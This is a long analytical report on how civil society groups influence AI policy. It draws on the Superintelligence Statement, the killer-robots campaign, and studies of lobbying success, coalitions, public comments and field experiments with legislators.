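The Future of Life Institute, a specialist AI group, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform people at essentially every mental task. The signatories called for a ban on developing it until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably.

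The signatories included leading AI scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and many people from outside the field. Among them were Steve Bannon, who had opposed the US moratorium on state AI laws; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, also signed.

All the signatories signed as individuals, so the statement is only indirect evidence about what civil society groups can do. A friar's signature does not commit his church. A charity's director can sign such a text without asking the trustees, but a legislator then cannot tell whether the charity or its members agree.

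Bannon and Rice disagree about most things, so their agreement shows legislators that people on both the right and the left share the worry. It doesn't help legislators decide how a ban would work, who would judge the scientific consensus or how much public support would be enough.

No legislature has adopted the ban, and it is unclear whether any legislator has used the statement to draft or amend a bill. The closest match among the cases here is Alex Sobel's private member's bill in the UK, which would also ban superintelligence. But the bill defines the banned systems by the damage they could do to national security and does not make the ban depend on scientific consensus and public support. Specialist groups had been calling for limits on superintelligence for years, so the similar aim is weak evidence that this statement inspired the bill.

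### Thirteen years of talks about killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has lasted long enough to show what can happen after an issue reaches the agenda. Human rights and humanitarian organisations, including Human Rights Watch, launched it in early 2013 to seek an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

The campaigners made public statements, but they and their allies in AI research also spoke privately with diplomats, made videos that spread widely online and organised open letters (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a letter published in July 2015. The humanitarian groups knew about the laws of war and the researchers knew what the machines might do, so neither had to claim expertise they lacked.

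The first result came quickly, in late 2013, when the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, agreed to begin discussing autonomous weapons. The Campaign probably deserves some of the credit, but governments also heard the same message from within the UN that year, when Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, called for a halt to the development of these weapons.

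Agreement on rules took far longer. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva decided to start developing them. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

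In 2020 Belfield thought the Campaign's prospects looked similar to those of the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns at the same stage, but that now looks optimistic. The landmine campaign began in 1992 and had a treaty by 1997, and the cluster munitions campaign took from 2003 to 2008. In both cases, supportive governments negotiated a treaty outside the Convention, which makes decisions by consensus. Most of the talks on autonomous weapons stayed inside the Convention, so a few military powers could delay them.

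Leaving a slow forum also has a drawback, because the main powers may not join the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies it was meant to control. A campaign on frontier AI would therefore face the same choice between a slow forum that includes the main powers and a faster one that they can ignore.

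It is hard to know how much persistence contributed to the November decision. Without the Campaign, governments might have dropped the subject during the years when nothing happened. But military use of AI has also grown, which makes the decision weaker evidence for persistence than if the weapons had stayed hypothetical. Guterres has also pressed for a ban himself, and in July he called killer robots "morally repugnant" and said international law must prohibit them.

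### Where military AI differs from frontier models

Guterres told the Geneva meeting that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, but that the same models and chips were now being used on the battlefield. Civilian and military AI overlap, but campaigners face different problems with each.

A ban on autonomous weapons targets one use, in which a machine chooses whom to attack without human control. Governments can argue about how much control is enough, but the act that campaigners want to stop is easy to picture. A frontier model can both write a school essay and help with a cyberattack, so a rule on such models has to cover how companies build and test them, or pick out dangerous uses one by one.

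The governments that would have to accept a weapons ban also want the weapons, and a country that gives them up may fear that its enemies won't. Private companies bear much of the burden of frontier model rules, so a government can require testing without weakening its own army. This should make domestic rules easier to win, though an international limit on the most capable models would raise the same fear of falling behind.

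Both campaigns have few victims to point to. Belfield expected the case for a weapons ban to stay weaker until there were data on the harm, which could come only after armies used the weapons. Similarly, data on the harm from a bioweapon made with a frontier model could come only after someone used it. Child protection groups can already cite victims, helpline records and abuse images, which may partly explain why politicians have acted faster on their requests.

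The biggest difference is time. No general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT was available when the Campaign began in 2013. Rules on frontier models that took 13 years would probably describe systems companies had long since stopped using. A group with patience but little technical knowledge might do better to campaign for a lasting process, such as independent tests that experts update every year, than for a detailed standard.

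### Whether statements set the agenda

Supporters of broad statements can reply that changing a text was never the immediate aim. On their view, a statement makes a problem harder to ignore, and other people later turn that attention into law. The claim is plausible, but a group can make it about any statement that has had no visible effect. It needs evidence of some other kind:

- Officials add the subject to a formal agenda soon after the statement, when they had not already planned to.
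- Attention in parliaments and the press rises and stays up, while attention to similar subjects without a statement does not.
- Legislators cite the statement or use its distinctive wording in debates and drafts.
- Minutes or interviews show that officials discussed it before they acted.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots meets the first test fairly well, since governments agreed to take up the subject the year it launched. But the Campaign was also lobbying diplomats, so its success is weak evidence that statements alone work. Belfield credits the AI community with putting autonomous weapons "firmly on the international agenda", but accepts that this had not been enough for a ban.

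The July statement on children is weaker evidence of influence. Governments had already planned the coalition, and child safety had been a priority for G7 leaders under France's presidency. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) calls children's rights "a headlining issue" at the Dialogue, but the subject would probably have been prominent without the statement. The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a fairer test. If governments there discuss compulsory testing before release, and their papers refer to the ten measures, 5Rights will have a stronger claim to have influenced them. South Korea belongs to the children's coalition and its ambassador will co-chair that meeting, so the signatories know whom to approach.

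Critics object that signing a statement takes a group almost no effort and commits governments to almost nothing. The organisers of the July statement partly agree. They wrote that there was already "no shortage of principles, commitments, or guidance" and that governments had failed to act on them. The UN's committee on children's rights explained in 2021 how governments should protect children in the digital world, yet five years later the signatories still found children largely missing from national AI strategies. This counts against the view that non-binding texts turn into law if enough of them accumulate.

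Such texts can still help campaigners. The July signatories based almost every measure on a paragraph of that 2021 guidance, so they could say they were asking governments to keep existing promises. A small charity without a lawyer can reuse those references in its own country, though the results will depend on how it follows up.

Statements seem to work better when the signatories can withhold something. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would stop working with KAIST, a South Korean university, because of its links to an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The same month, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Defense Department, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract. Both groups had skills the institutions needed, and both made one specific demand.

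Even that kind of success can be temporary. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025.

Some children's charities have things that AI companies need, even though they can't threaten to stop doing AI research. Under Guterres's third rule, a chatbot would have to connect a distressed child to human support, which in many countries would mean a children's helpline. Helplines could refuse to be listed until a company lets outsiders test how its chatbot responds to a child in crisis. They would have to weigh this carefully, because a refusal could leave a child with nobody to call.

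## What studies of many lobbying campaigns find

The campaigns described so far left a record because something happened, such as a Senate vote, a veto or a new ban. Charities that write to a minister and get no reply seldom publicise it. If 100 groups each ask for a different change and ten get theirs by luck, those ten will issue press releases and most of the other 90 will keep quiet. A reader who collects success stories will conclude that asking works. Political scientists try to avoid this mistake by studying many campaigns at once, including those that failed.

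Histories of policy can mislead in a similar way. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that the groups policy historians credit with significant policy changes in the United States are often advocacy groups that claim to represent the public. Businesses and trade associations are much more numerous. Advocacy groups may be better at winning large changes, or historians may notice a public campaign more easily than a private conversation. The influence that historians report has not grown dramatically since the 1960s, although the number of lobbyists has.

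### What the studies count as success

Most of these studies measure preference attainment. The largest, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), gave a side two points if it got the outcome it wanted, one if it got part of it and none if it failed. A high score means the policy ended up near the group's preference, whatever the reason.

For example, suppose a consumer body wants AI companies to report serious incidents within three days, a trade association wants thirty, and the government settles on five. The consumer body has done much better by this measure. But if officials originally planned to require reports within one day, the trade association may have been the only group that changed anything.

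Everyone on the same side of an issue also gets the same score, so a charity that only signed a letter scores as highly as an ally that spent months negotiating the text.

Some researchers compare wording instead. In *Power to the Partner*, Dwidar (2022) used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of each public comment on a proposed US federal rule reappeared in the final rule. This comes closer to measuring influence, because a distinctive phrase rarely appears in both by chance. But a comment can overlap with the final rule because both repeat the agency's draft, and the software would miss cases where a group persuaded the agency to delete a clause.

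### Why most campaigns for change fail

To include obscure issues and failed campaigns in their sample, Baumgartner and colleagues picked lobbying organisations at random, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to how much Medicaid pays clinical social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

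Policy was unchanged on almost seven in ten of the 98 issues after two years, and on six in ten after four. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. Lobbying lasted at least six years on 62 of the issues.

These results make the defeat of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws less surprising. The groups that opposed it were defending the status quo, in which states could regulate AI, and the status quo usually survives. The EU's ban on nudification tools is a rarer result because campaigners won a new rule, though they were able to add it to a bill that the Commission and many companies already wanted to pass.

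The researchers also estimated how a side's chances after two years depended on its resources and on the president's administration:

| Side and condition | Weaker position | Stronger position |
|---|---|---|
| Defending existing policy, by resources compared with opponents | 76% | 94% |
| Seeking change, by resources compared with opponents | 17% | 32% |
| Defending existing policy, by the administration's position | 29% if it wants change | 88% if it is not pushing for change |
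| Seeking change, by the administration's position | 6% if it defends existing policy | 24% if it does not |

The first two rows compare a side at the 20th percentile of relative resources with one at the 80th. Even a well-resourced side seeking change was much less likely to succeed than a poorly resourced side defending the existing policy.

The administration's position made the biggest difference, although it sought change on only 12 of the issues and defended existing policy on 18. It may also prefer to back changes likely to happen anyway. Still, the pattern was similar in Britain, where campaigners mostly got the AI clauses that ministers supported and lost the ones that ministers opposed. President Trump made no specific public statement about the 2025 moratorium, and its opponents might have had a harder time if he had campaigned for it.

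### What money buys

Business corporations in the sample spent an average of about $1.05 million on lobbying, compared with $178,000 for citizens' groups. Yet the side that spent more on lobbying won on only 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. According to a synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

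One reason is that rich and poor organisations often end up on the same side. Another is that a powerful campaign tends to provoke a powerful response. Baumgartner and colleagues found a large imbalance in resources on only 19 issues. Policy changed on one of the seven issues where defenders of existing policy had the advantage, and on five of the twelve where challengers had it. The latter is about the same rate as in the whole sample after four years. Money seems to have been more useful for blocking changes than for winning them.

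This is only partly reassuring for a charity that disagrees with a large AI company. Existing policy may reflect what companies lobbied for in earlier years, and money can keep an issue from being raised at all. Money can also affect how hard an ally works, which a study of votes would not show. One lobbyist told the researchers about a legislator who voted as the lobbyist wanted but would not press his colleagues to do the same. The lobbyist thought the legislator was hoping for donations from business, particularly high-tech companies.

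The data are also old, because lobbyists gave these interviews years before the US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision let companies and unions spend without limit on independent election campaigning. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the same 98 issues to ask whether business groups have gained an advantage since then.

Support from committee leaders and senior department officials was one of the few factors that correlated with success, though only weakly (between 0.10 and 0.18, depending on the measure). Citizens' groups averaged 2.3 such allies and corporations 2.7, a much smaller gap than in spending. A children's charity may be able to win over a committee chair even though it can't match an AI company's budget. These findings fit Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbying works mainly by helping allies who have the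 power to act.

### Whether broad coalitions do better

Many open letters assume that a policymaker will take a request more seriously if many different groups support it. Three studies tested this in different settings. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, looked at lobbying coalitions in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Lorenz studied committees in the US Congress and describes the work in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments that groups co-signed and sent to US federal agencies.

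| Study | Sample | Success means | Effect of diversity | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | 122 coalitions on 50 issues | The coalition got the policy it wanted | Positive on issues with a lot of lobbying, negative on quiet ones | Not the main question |
| Lorenz | Over 4,700 bills, 2005 to 2014 | A committee took up the bill | Positive | Negative |
| Dwidar | Nearly 350 proposed rules, 2005 to 2015 | The agency adopted the coalition's recommendations | Positive | Positive |
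| Baumgartner and colleagues | 214 sides on 98 issues | The side got the outcome it wanted | Not tested directly | No clear effect |

A lobbying coalition's diversity is a better predictor of success than its size. Lorenz attributes this to committee chairs having little time and preferring bills that could go on to pass. If organisations from unrelated industries and causes support a bill, it probably appeals to legislators from many kinds of district. A chair can infer much less from a long list of similar organisations. In 2017, for instance, more organisations opposed the Republican tax bill than supported it, but the supporters represented a wider range of interests, and the bill passed.

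This resembles the earlier endorsement example, in which fifty signatures collected by one organiser were worth no more than the organiser's own. But groups may also choose to support bills they expect to advance, in which case a bill's good prospects would partly explain why its coalition is diverse.

Lorenz measured whether bills got through committee, so the governor's veto of California's SB 1047 does not necessarily contradict these findings. Unions, performers, women's groups and parents' groups all supported the bill, and it passed the legislature. A broad coalition may help a bill get a hearing but have little effect on a governor who thinks the bill is too strict.

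Broad support could soon matter more in Washington. Lorenz found that diverse coalitions had more effect when the president's party did not control both chambers of Congress, since a bill then has to satisfy a wider range of people. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trump will still be president when the new Congress meets in January. A frontier AI bill backed by conservative family groups as well as unions should therefore have an advantage over one backed only by progressive groups.

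However, the studies define diversity differently. Lorenz counted industries and causes, so the letter from more than 130 groups against the Great American AI Act would probably count as diverse. Its signatories included a service workers' union, a conservation group and a consumer federation. But it would look less diverse to a Republican who saw that a progressive organisation had collected the signatures.

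It is unclear how much bipartisan support helps. In the Niskanen Center podcast on polarised interest groups, the political scientist Jesse Crosson worries that groups aligned with one party may fail to build the coalitions they need to pass laws. But Dwidar found that federal agencies favoured coalitions of different kinds of organisation, not bipartisan ones. Both could be right, because agencies don't need legislators' votes to make rules.

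Older research is divided on whether coalitions help. Dwidar lists four studies that found no connection with policy outcomes or a negative one, and five that found a positive one. Some alliances of unusual partners may fail because the partners have to agree on a text and each risks annoying its own supporters. *Strange Bedfellows*, a book on the 1996 US welfare reform, is more favourable to alliances, but it covers a single policy. The advocates for the poor it describes chose their partners issue by issue instead of joining one permanent coalition.

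Two alliances in the 98-issue study show what a group can get from a richer partner. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3% tax on calls recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican-Americans, which had their own reasons to oppose the tax, to put a "human face" on the campaign. The companies paid for all of it, but the campaign failed. AIDS organisations and drug companies, who usually disagree about prices, jointly sought public money for AIDS drugs and succeeded. The companies contributed $5,000 each and the AIDS organisations $500 each. In both alliances the poorer groups supplied a public reputation that the companies lacked, much as Common Sense Media did in its deal with OpenAI.

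### Whether public attention helps

Scandals and press coverage seemed to help several of the AI campaigns, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no correlation between the attention an issue received and whether policy changed (0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four). Of the four most prominent issues on which policy changed significantly, three were major presidential initiatives. The president's involvement probably attracted the attention, so these cases are poor evidence that publicity produces new laws. The Grok scandal in Britain is a partial exception. It seems to have hastened a promise to regulate chatbots, but not the duties that campaigners wanted.

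Attention may instead affect what kind of lobbying works. Junk found that more diverse coalitions did better on issues that many groups lobbied on, but worse on issues that few groups did. She suggests that when many groups are lobbying, politicians worry more about the backlash if they ignore broad opinion, and coalition members have more reason to settle their differences.

Dwidar found the reverse in US agencies, where coalitions had more influence when an issue received less attention. The two studies may not conflict. Junk measured attention by the number of groups lobbying, and she mostly had elected politicians in mind. Agency officials have to justify a rule on legal and factual grounds, so they may have less to fear from public anger. When few people comment on a rule, each comment is also a larger share of what officials have to read.

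For a non-specialist group, this suggests that an unusual alliance is probably most useful while a legislature is debating a prominent AI bill. Later, when officials are writing the detailed rules and the press has stopped covering the issue, a smaller group of organisations with something specific to say may be just as effective.

### What happens to written comments

Once a law passes, officials often have to ask for public comments before they write the detailed rules. Anyone can comment, but businesses have tended to have more influence. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on over 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of those commenting.

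*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015), a later study of more than 1,500 regulations, looked at a less visible stage, the White House's review of agencies' drafts. It found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied the reviewers, but it found no such effect for public interest groups. However, according to The Regulatory Review's *OIRA’s Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), there were only a handful of cases in which public interest groups alone had lobbied the reviewers. That is too few to show that these groups would fail if they lobbied more often.

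Success also depends on the type of request. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the policy itself succeeded significantly less often. A group that counts every edit it has won may therefore be counting mostly wording changes, which are easier to get.

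As in the California and British cases, officials seem readier to fix or clarify a rule than to make it more burdensome.

Many campaigns ask supporters to send in copies of the same letter. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues studied more than 1,000 of these mass comment campaigns on 22 rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency responded to the vast majority of the campaigns, but its final rules matched little of what the campaigns asked for. Most of the letters were a few sentences long and said only whether the sender supported the rule, so they gave officials little they could use to defend a rule in court.

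Some mass campaigns look successful but may have changed nothing. The EPA received over a million comments on a 2015 rule about which waters federal law protects. About 90% came from mass campaigns, and 87% of all comments supported the rule, which the agency then adopted. But the supporters were asking the EPA to do what it had already proposed. A better example of influence is the opposition to the Federal Communications Commission's 2014 plan to let internet providers sell faster access. The commission changed its plan after large campaigns against it.

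Balla and his colleagues compared mass letters with detailed comments, but an organisation often sends both. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord gives the example of the Sierra Club, an environmental group whose lawyers write long technical comments while its digital team collects short letters from supporters. He argues that researchers should judge the whole campaign, because the letters may give the lawyers' arguments more political weight.

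Judge-Lord tested this on a random sample of rules and still found little evidence that public pressure directly made a coalition more successful. Pressure did seem to bring in members of Congress, and coalitions with more support from Congress did better, but members more often sided with coalitions led by businesses. He also points out that groups may decide whether to start a mass campaign based on their expected chances of winning. If they save such campaigns for difficult fights, the campaigns will look less effective than they are.

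The evidence on comments is broadly consistent with the AI cases in suggesting that detail helps. The Home Office could not have learned from a thousand identical letters about the victim-specific models that the Internet Watch Foundation found. But detail was not always enough. The EU coalition's request on children's data was precise and still failed.

A charity with one policy officer would probably do better to write a few good pages on the clause it understands than to organise a mass campaign, unless the campaign could persuade a legislator to contact the agency too. Opportunities to comment on frontier AI rules may become more common in the United States if Congress leaves officials to set the detailed requirements, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done.

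### What groups wanted from the EU AI Act

Studies of AI policy have measured what groups want more often than what they get. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to a public consultation the European Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. The submissions came from businesses, NGOs, research institutes and other organisations based in the EU.

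Every type of organisation had concerns about AI and supported some mandatory regulation, but businesses were less worried and wanted looser rules. This gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, perhaps because companies there had more to lose from strict regulation. A charity in one of those countries can expect more disagreement with local businesses than a charity elsewhere.

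Almost everyone wanted some mandatory rules and could claim some success when the EU adopted them, so it is hard to work out who influenced the Act. A useful study would have to look at narrower questions the groups disagreed on, such as whether a company may assess its own system or must pay someone else to do it. The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so its responses are weak evidence of what these groups would have wanted for today's frontier models.

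The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would be a better test, because its drafters received hundreds of submissions at each stage. Researchers could record what each submission asked for and check whether the next draft moved towards it. They would still have to separate requests that changed the drafters' minds from requests for things the drafters already planned to do. They could look for changes that only one or two groups had requested, because a popular request is hard to trace to any one group. They would also need to know what developers said in their separate workshops with the drafters, since a company might have prompted a change that a charity also requested.

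## What experiments on contacting legislators show

A charity usually chooses which legislators to contact, so it is hard to tell what the contact achieved. Suppose a children's charity writes to 50 members of a 100-seat chamber, picking those who already care about child safety. Forty of them (80%) vote for its bill, compared with 15 (30%) of the 50 who got no letter. The gap might have been just as large without the letters. This kind of comparison can also understate the effect of contact. If the charity writes only to waverers, it may win some of them over and still find that they support the bill less often than the allies it didn't contact.

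*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes both biases in research on political donations. Researchers can adjust only for the differences between legislators that they have measured. In an experiment, they choose at random which legislators get the letter. With enough legislators, the two groups will be similar on average in party, ideology and everything else, including things nobody recorded, so a large difference in their votes probably comes from the letter.

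### Emails and phone calls from constituents

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran one such experiment with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's supporters emailed only one group. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) reports that the emails had a significant positive effect on two pivotal votes. *Ask the expert* (Bergan, 2023) puts the effect at 20 percentage points.

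That is a large effect for an average of three emails per legislator, the figure given in *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post also points out that each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so even three emails on one bill may have stood out.

The estimate is also imprecise. If each group had 60 legislators and their votes split about evenly, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 2 to 38 points. Adjusting for party and past votes can narrow that range, but a sample of 120 is too small to distinguish a modest effect from a very large one.

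In 2011 Bergan and Richard Cole tested phone calls to legislators in Michigan, where the School-Community Health Alliance was campaigning for a law requiring schools to have an anti-bullying policy. They randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65. A consulting firm rang constituents, told them about a student who had killed himself after an assault, and offered to put them through to their legislator. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports that the calls raised a legislator's probability of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

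This estimate is uncertain too. With four groups of equal size and evenly split votes, the margin of error would be about 19 points, which is larger than the effect. Bergan and Cole reduced the uncertainty by balancing the groups on party, committee membership and earlier positions on bullying bills before assigning the calls. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, the results in both states were statistically significant, but two experiments, each on a single issue, are weak evidence for a general rule.

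Legislators who received 65 calls were not swayed more than those who received 22. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a few calls may be enough. However, the groups were too small to rule out some benefit from extra calls.

Both campaigns relied on voters, who needed no expertise in tobacco or school policy. A union or faith group with members in many districts could do the same by asking them to call about an AI bill. A charity with a well-known name but few local supporters would find this harder.

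A group also has to persuade its own members to take part. In an experiment that Magee describes, Hahrie Han divided the 3,750 members of a healthcare reform organisation into three groups and asked them to sign a pledge. Of those who got a standard email, 3.7% signed, compared with 8.9% of those whose email mentioned their past contact with the organisation and 11.0% of those whose email repeated their own words from a survey.

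### How many votes twelve points would win

Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100, and constituents call every member. If the Michigan estimate applied there, the calls would add 12 votes on average. An increase of that size would change the result only if the bill would otherwise have received between 39 and 50 votes.

The table also shows what happens if constituents call only half of the members, chosen at random, or if the true effect is a third as large.

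| Effect of the calls | Members called | Extra votes | The calls change the result if the bill would otherwise get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 100 | 12 | 39 to 50 votes |
| 12 points | 50 | 6 | 45 to 50 votes |
| 4 points | 100 | 4 | 47 to 50 votes |
| 4 points | 50 | 2 | 49 or 50 votes |

The 12 points are an average over all members, including those who would have voted yes without a call. If 45 of 100 members already support the bill, the calls would have to win over 12 of the other 55, which is more than a fifth. That may be realistic for a bullying bill that few people have heard of, but it seems optimistic for a bill that party leaders and large companies oppose.

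A smoking ban failed by one vote in New Hampshire in 2006, according to The Dartmouth's *NH smoking ban fails by single vote* (2006). A few emails could have mattered in a vote that close. The following year, the governor signed a law making restaurants and bars smoke-free, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Hampshire's Smoke-Free Law is Historic Step for Health* (2007).

In Britain, Baroness Kidron lost the last Lords vote on her proposed chatbot offences by 121 to 115, and would have won if four peers had changed sides. But peers have no constituents to call them, and the Commons could have rejected the offences again. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, so switching 12 votes would not have changed the result.

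### Telling legislators what their districts think

Constituents who call are not a random sample of voters, but a survey can give legislators a more representative picture. In 2008 Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session, and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

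The size of the effect is disputed. Legislators talk to each other, so some who did not receive the results may have heard about them from colleagues. This would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, tried to account for this and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large. Coppock (2016) later published a correction because a coding error had made some of the results wrong. The concern about shared information is still reasonable, but the larger estimate is not safe to use.

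A non-specialist group could commission district surveys on AI, perhaps jointly with others, since a survey of 10,000 people is expensive. This could backfire if the survey shows that a legislator's constituents disagree with the group, because the legislator may become more confident in opposing it. Many voters may also have no settled view on, say, who should hire a model's auditor, in which case their answers will depend heavily on the wording of the question.

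### Who gets a meeting

Kalla and Broockman's own experiment took place in the US Congress. CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation, wanted members of the House to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013 it emailed 191 congressional offices, all of one party, asking each to meet about a dozen local CREDO members. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns. The emails described them as "local campaign donors" to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" to the other 127.

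| Most senior person the office offered | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the description had no effect. Donors were clearly offered meetings with more senior people, although the numbers are small. Eight of 64 offices offered them a chief of staff or the member, compared with three of 127 offices in the other group. The experiment provides little evidence that donors were more likely to get a meeting of any kind.

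The results for constituents are more relevant to a charity that gives no campaign money. Two emails were enough to get a meeting in more than four out of ten offices, but usually with junior or mid-level staff. Being local probably helped. Magee describes two laboratory experiments, with 69 and 96 congressional staff, in which requests from constituents had an advantage but requests from political action committees, which give money to candidates, did not. But staff planning an imaginary diary may not behave as they would at work, which is a good reason to trust the field experiment more on the effect of money.

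These meetings may not have changed any policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions across the two groups, and the House never voted on it. With so few cosponsors, the experiment can't show whether better access leads to more support.

### Expert briefings that had no clear effect

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments in two state legislatures to test whether lobbyists can win support by giving legislators information about a bill. The lobbyists all had good relationships there and were working on real bills that mattered to them.

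| Date and subject | Who informed legislators, and how | Sign of support | Estimated effect | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, veterans | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsoring a bill | −1.2 points | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| 2016, higher education | College lobbyist, by email | Tweet | −1.4 points | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| 2017, higher education | Same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweet | −0.9 points | −4.2 to 2.4 |
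| 2018, higher education | Head of a trade association, by email | Tweet | 0.0 points | No tweets in either group |

The results count against effects as large as Michigan's 12 points in the first three cases, but they don't prove that the information had no effect. The tweets are weak evidence because so few legislators posted any. In the 2016 and 2017 education experiments, all the legislators got an email asking for support, and a randomly chosen group received the research with it. Those two experiments therefore tested the effect of adding a factsheet, not the effect of being contacted.

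The veterans experiment is the closest to what a non-specialist group might do. The advocate was a disabled veteran who raised money for other veterans and had once interned in the legislature. He briefed 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, in person, on a subject he knew well. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he was meant to cover, while the comparison group cosponsored 16.3%. This result casts doubt on the idea that targeted expertise wins votes.

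A member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information, and they cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. But the staff member had, by chance, been assigned more of the popular bills. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated an effect of 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. They infer that legislators trust neutral staff more than outside advocates. An earlier experiment in the same legislature supports this more strongly, because briefings by the staff member raised cosponsorship by about 5 points. A charity might therefore do better to give its evidence to a committee's researchers than to rely on briefing each member itself.

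All four experiments began after legislators or their staff had drafted the bills, so the experiments can't show whether a group could have changed a clause earlier, as Public Knowledge may have done with the FRONTIER Act. They also didn't measure whether allies worked harder, the main effect that Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory predicts. An ally who had already cosponsored a bill could have used the veteran's briefing to defend it in committee, and the experiment would not have recorded this.

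Camp and colleagues also describe two experiments by other researchers. Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. This fits the difference between the Michigan result and the briefings. Legislators learn from a constituent's call that a voter cares about the bill, but they learn little from a call that a lobbyist is employed to make.

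In one experiment, Grose and colleagues found that lobbying a legislator's staff over dinner raised the legislator's public support for the policy by 12 points, but lobbying them in the capitol building did not. The length or friendliness of a conversation may matter more than the facts in it. Many charities would be uncomfortable lobbying over dinner, but they can get to know staff in other ways.

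There is less experimental evidence on relationships that last for years. Magee describes a trial in 15 American communities in which organisers spent two and a half years trying to reduce alcohol sales to young people. They held 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents. The campaign changed the practices of police, shops and event organisers. Residents could visit these local institutions, so the trial is a better guide to a campaign about AI in one town's schools than to one about frontier models.

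### Messages and messengers

In the earlier endorsement example, support was more informative when it was unexpected. Adam Berinsky tested a similar idea on the public in an experiment that Magee also describes. He showed some participants a false rumour that the 2010 US healthcare law would create "death panels", and some of them a correction as well.

| What participants read | Support for the law |
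|---|---|
| Nothing about the rumour | 51% |
| The rumour alone | 42% |
| The rumour and a correction from a Democrat | 37% |
| The rumour and a nonpartisan correction | 46% |
| The rumour and a correction from a Republican | 48% |

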